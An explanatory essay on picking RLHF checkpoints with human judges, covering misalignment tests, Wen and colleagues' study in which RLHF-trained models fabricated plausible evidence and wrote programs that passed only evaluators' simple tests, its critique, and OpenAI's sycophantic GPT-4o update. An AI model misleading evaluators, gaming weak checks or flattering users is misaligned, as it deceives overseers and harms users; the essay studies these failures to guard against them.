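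*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the argument using pass rates rather than nats. It discusses tests for misalignment (a model having goals its developers did not intend), but the arithmetic applies to other tests. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, as do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who keeps the test out of training and takes the first model to pass it has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

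If the developer instead rewards models for passing, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance of getting an aligned one stays at about 10%. According to the post, selecting with a test therefore differs in kind from training on it, but selection helps little when the test is weak and few candidates are aligned. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, selection raises the chance to just 2%.

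A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that a test can lose its value even when nobody trains on it, if training rewards something very similar. RLHF fits that description because the reward model learned from labelers' choices, and the judges who compare checkpoints may be the same labelers with the same instructions. If training in the example raised the share of bad models that pass from 10% to 90%, good and bad models would pass equally often, and selecting those that pass would leave the chance of a good one at 10%.

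The reply also rejects the opposite rule, that a developer should always keep a good test out of training. Training on the test makes it less informative but may produce more aligned models. In the example, if training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, it would do as well as using the test to select models, even if the test then became worthless. A developer with a few thousand new human judgments faces a similar choice between using them to improve the reward model and using them to check its results.

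### How much bias a stopping rule can tolerate

The quality curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their simulated PPO runs makes it possible to estimate the damage from a shared bias. Suppose quality follows d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and that judges also like something that grows steadily with d, such as length. If this adds bd to their ratings, they will in effect see

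d(α + b − β log d)

This is the same curve with a larger α, so it peaks farther from the starting model, at e^(b/β) times the ideal distance. At the ideal distance d*, the real gain is βd* and the bias is bd*, so the ratio of bias to real gain is x = b/β. The checkpoint the judges prefer has e^(2x) times the ideal KL and achieves a fraction e^x(1 − x) of the largest possible real gain.

| Bias at the best checkpoint, relative to the real gain | KL of the judges' choice, relative to the ideal | Share of peak gain kept |
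|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 99% |
| 25% | 1.6 times | 96% |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 82% |
| 75% | 4.5 times | 53% |
| 100% | 7.4 times | 0% |

Human judges can be noticeably biased and still choose well. But if the bias is as large as the real gain, they choose a checkpoint no better than the starting model, and their ratings show a gain 2.7 times as large as the largest real gain available. These figures depend on the fitted curve and on a bias that keeps growing. If the bias levels off, for example because answers reach a maximum length, it will shift the choice less.

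Length is the best-measured bias. In OpenAI's summarization project, it accounted for roughly a third of the larger RLHF model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. In the formula, x is also the share of the apparent gain at the judges' chosen checkpoint that is due to bias. If judges had chosen that model and the extra length had been worth nothing to readers, x would be about one third. The model would then have had about twice the ideal KL and achieved 93% of the possible gain.

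Adjusting for length can remove most of this error. Confidence and agreement with the user are harder to adjust for because a program can't count them the way it counts words.

### Judges who approve wrong answers

Judges make a more serious error when they can't tell whether an answer is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured human approval and correctness separately, before and after PPO. They used two tasks with known correct answers and models of about 7 billion parameters.

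In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens. The team trained one policy against a reward model built from human ratings of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average. The model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

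The team hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The judges evaluated 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written each answer, and they never saw the same question twice. They earned more for correct verdicts.

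| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. (The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.) With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If correctness had not changed, the figures would imply that they wrongly approved about 11 more answers in every 100 and wrongly rejected about 5 more. In programming, almost all of the increase in errors came from approving wrong programs.

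Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% and 76% in the two reading experiments and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people didn't cause the effect.

The evaluators' comments help explain their mistakes. The starting model's fabricated evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the model invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.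 The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed an evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on correctness itself and had people evaluate them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer who chose between the two kinds of policy by human approval would probably have kept the one that was less often correct.

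A stopping rule that relied on these evaluators would have favored the trained policy over the starting model in all three experiments, and a larger sample would have made the developer more confident in the mistake. The developer might not have caught it by reading a few dozen answers, either. Wen and colleagues warn that the same arguments can mislead developers who spot-check outputs. The team compared only the beginning and end of each run, so we can't tell whether an intermediate checkpoint was better than both.

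### More time, better tools and separate checks

In three minutes, an evaluator could read only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in the reading task. A passage of that length has around 3,800 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the three-minute limit, so they did not measure how much a longer limit would have helped.

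Careful reading costs more per answer, but a developer doesn't need it for every judgment. If four people each spent 20 minutes on each of 250 questions, the work would take 333 hours and cost about $6,700 at $20 an hour. The same money would buy almost 6,700 three-minute judgments, but those would be of little use if they were wrong half the time. A sensible compromise is to find the leading checkpoints with quick judgments, then use careful ones to compare them with an early checkpoint, which quick judges may have dismissed for being less persuasive.

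The programmers could run the code, but this misled them because they relied on the kind of simple test that training had taught the policy to pass. A separate set of difficult tests would have shown the developer that correctness had hardly improved. Where a program can check correctness, developers should use that check directly and ask people to judge what it can't measure, such as whether an explanation is clear. For answers that make factual claims, someone other than the preference judges can check a sample of claims against sources and report the error rate separately from the win rate.

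Language models could also help judges by criticizing an answer, breaking a task into parts or debating both sides, but according to Wen and colleagues, most studies of such help have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy.

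### A failed replication

Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reading experiments had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. So the policy often couldn't find the correct answer, and the reward models, which received no passage at all, could only reward arguments that sounded right.

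They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. Next, they kept the other changes but went back to giving the policy shortened passages and the reward model no passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

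The critics' evidence is also limited. They retrained a policy in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming experiment had also cut off about a third of its prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

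The same version includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long document. The critics answer that the paper never mentions this choice, and that most developers would regard both features as bugs.

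The critics argue persuasively that the reading results can't show what a well-built RLHF run does by default. A narrower finding still holds: the human evaluators had the passage and still approved more wrong answers. This matters for a stopping rule because developers make mistakes in their training code, and held-out evaluation should reveal them. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A simple count would have done better than the judges here, because an evaluator who sees one answer at a time can't notice that pattern.

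### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the release. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judged those tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

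The expert testers, OpenAI staff who spent a lot of time talking with each new model before its release, were less happy. Some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. The testers' impressions were therefore the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

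Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings in its A/B tests, so the users' approval was not independent evidence. If users tend to reward agreement, both the training and the test favored a more agreeable model. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It gave no figure for how strongly users prefer agreement.

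The case also shows why developers find it hard to act on expert opinion. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before release, and relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. A vague complaint from a few testers looks weak next to so many good scores. But if the scores all miss the same problem, having many of them adds little evidence.

Recording how often testers object to updates that later turn out well would make such complaints easier to weigh. If each of ten testers independently objects to 10% of good updates, three or more will object to the same good update about 7% of the time. Three objections would then be a good reason to delay the release and investigate. OpenAI did not say how many of its testers had doubts about the April update, so we cannot apply this rule to that case.

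OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The company's account includes no results showing whether these changes work. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a post by a researcher whose team built tests for bad behavior, argues that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy but that the missing tests were only part of the problem.

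The GPT-4o update combined several separately tested changes, so it doesn't show when users' preferences and interests diverge during a single run. The lesson for checkpoint selection is that a developer who trains on users' ratings needs some other kind of human evidence to decide when to stop.

### Hired labelers and actual users

Chandna and colleagues distinguish optimizing for feedback from users from optimizing for feedback from hired annotators. They accept that user feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products, but doubt that the reading experiments reveal much about standard RLHF with annotators. Hired annotators follow written instructions, which can tell them to check facts or penalize flattery. They also have no personal stake in most of the answers. A user who asks whether to quit a job may welcome encouragement that an annotator would mark down.

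Labelers can choose the wrong checkpoint because they don't know what a user already understands or what happened after the user followed the advice. The prompts they judge may also differ from those that users send. Suppose people prefer a late checkpoint to an early one for 60% of factual requests but only 45% of requests for personal advice. If 80% of the evaluation prompts are factual and the rest ask for personal advice, the late checkpoint wins 57% of the comparisons, so the developer keeps it. But if only 25% of users' requests are factual and the rest ask for personal advice, people would prefer the late checkpoint for only about 49% of them, and the developer should have kept the early one.

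This mismatch can develop after a developer has built its evaluation. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A developer can correct this by drawing new prompts from recent use, reporting the win rate for each kind of request, and weighting the results by how common each kind is. Labelers with relevant training can judge the specialist requests, but expertise only partly protects against mistakes. Wen and colleagues' evaluators all had experience in their task, and the team did not test whether more capable evaluators would have made fewer mistakes.

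### Harm that builds up over time

In most checkpoint comparisons, judges choose the better of two replies. A supportive reply may be the better of the two even though the same support, repeated every day, would do harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the April update, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

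Long use also raises the chance that a user will see a bad reply. If 2% of a model's replies confirm a user's false belief, a judge who reads one reply will usually miss the problem, but a user who reads 50 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such reply, assuming the replies are independent. But they are not independent, because earlier agreement becomes part of the conversation that the model continues. OpenAI also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally has this effect. Judges who see only new conversations, with an empty memory, would miss those cases.

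Developers can have people talk with each checkpoint for 20 or 30 turns and judge the whole conversation. Some of these conversations can follow scripts in which the user holds a false belief or becomes increasingly upset. Developers can also ask users several days later whether the advice was useful. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback, but did not explain how it would measure this or report what difference it made.

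Delayed ratings arrive too late to choose among eight checkpoints during a training run. A developer can reasonably run a four-week test on one or two finalists, alongside the model already in use. Long-term satisfaction can also mislead, because people may remain happy with advice that harms them. When a belief or decision has a known better answer, developers should measure what users believe or do after the conversation, as well as how much they liked it.

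### Rare failures and a safety veto

A win rate is also affected very little by rare failures, even if every judge recognizes them. Suppose a checkpoint gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 replies. A sample of 400 replies has a 33% chance of containing at least one. If one appears, the judge will presumably vote against it, but a loss on one prompt in 1,000 lowers the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is far smaller than the standard error of 2.5 points with 400 comparisons.

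If none of the 400 answers is dangerous, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.75%. People would have to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies, and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000. In its first account, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had received only one reply a week, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would have meant 50,000 bad answers every week.

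Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior, can find such failures with fewer prompts than ordinary testing. If the same failure occurs in one of every 50 answers to a known kind of risky prompt, about 150 of those prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers have to know where to look, so red teaming works better for known dangers than for new ones.

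The developer should remove every checkpoint that fails the safety tests, then choose among the rest by human preference. If the safety results are instead averaged with the win rate, a few extra points of preference can offset a dangerous fault.

In the example of aligned and misaligned models, passing one test raised the chance that a model was aligned from 10% to 50%. Passing a second, equally good test whose mistakes are independent raises it to 90%, because on average 8.1 of the 10 aligned models pass both tests, compared with 0.9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A second panel of similar judges, who like the same confident answers, would add much less. A factual check or a red-team exercise is more likely to catch what the preference judges miss.

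Vetoes also reject some good checkpoints. If a good checkpoint has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The developer may reasonably repeat a test that gives a doubtful result, but should fix the number of repeats beforehand, because a bad checkpoint that passes a test 10% of the time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

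Before the April update, OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a release, but they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It also evaluated models for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. None of the blocking tests covered sycophancy, so a sycophantic model that many users liked could pass them all.
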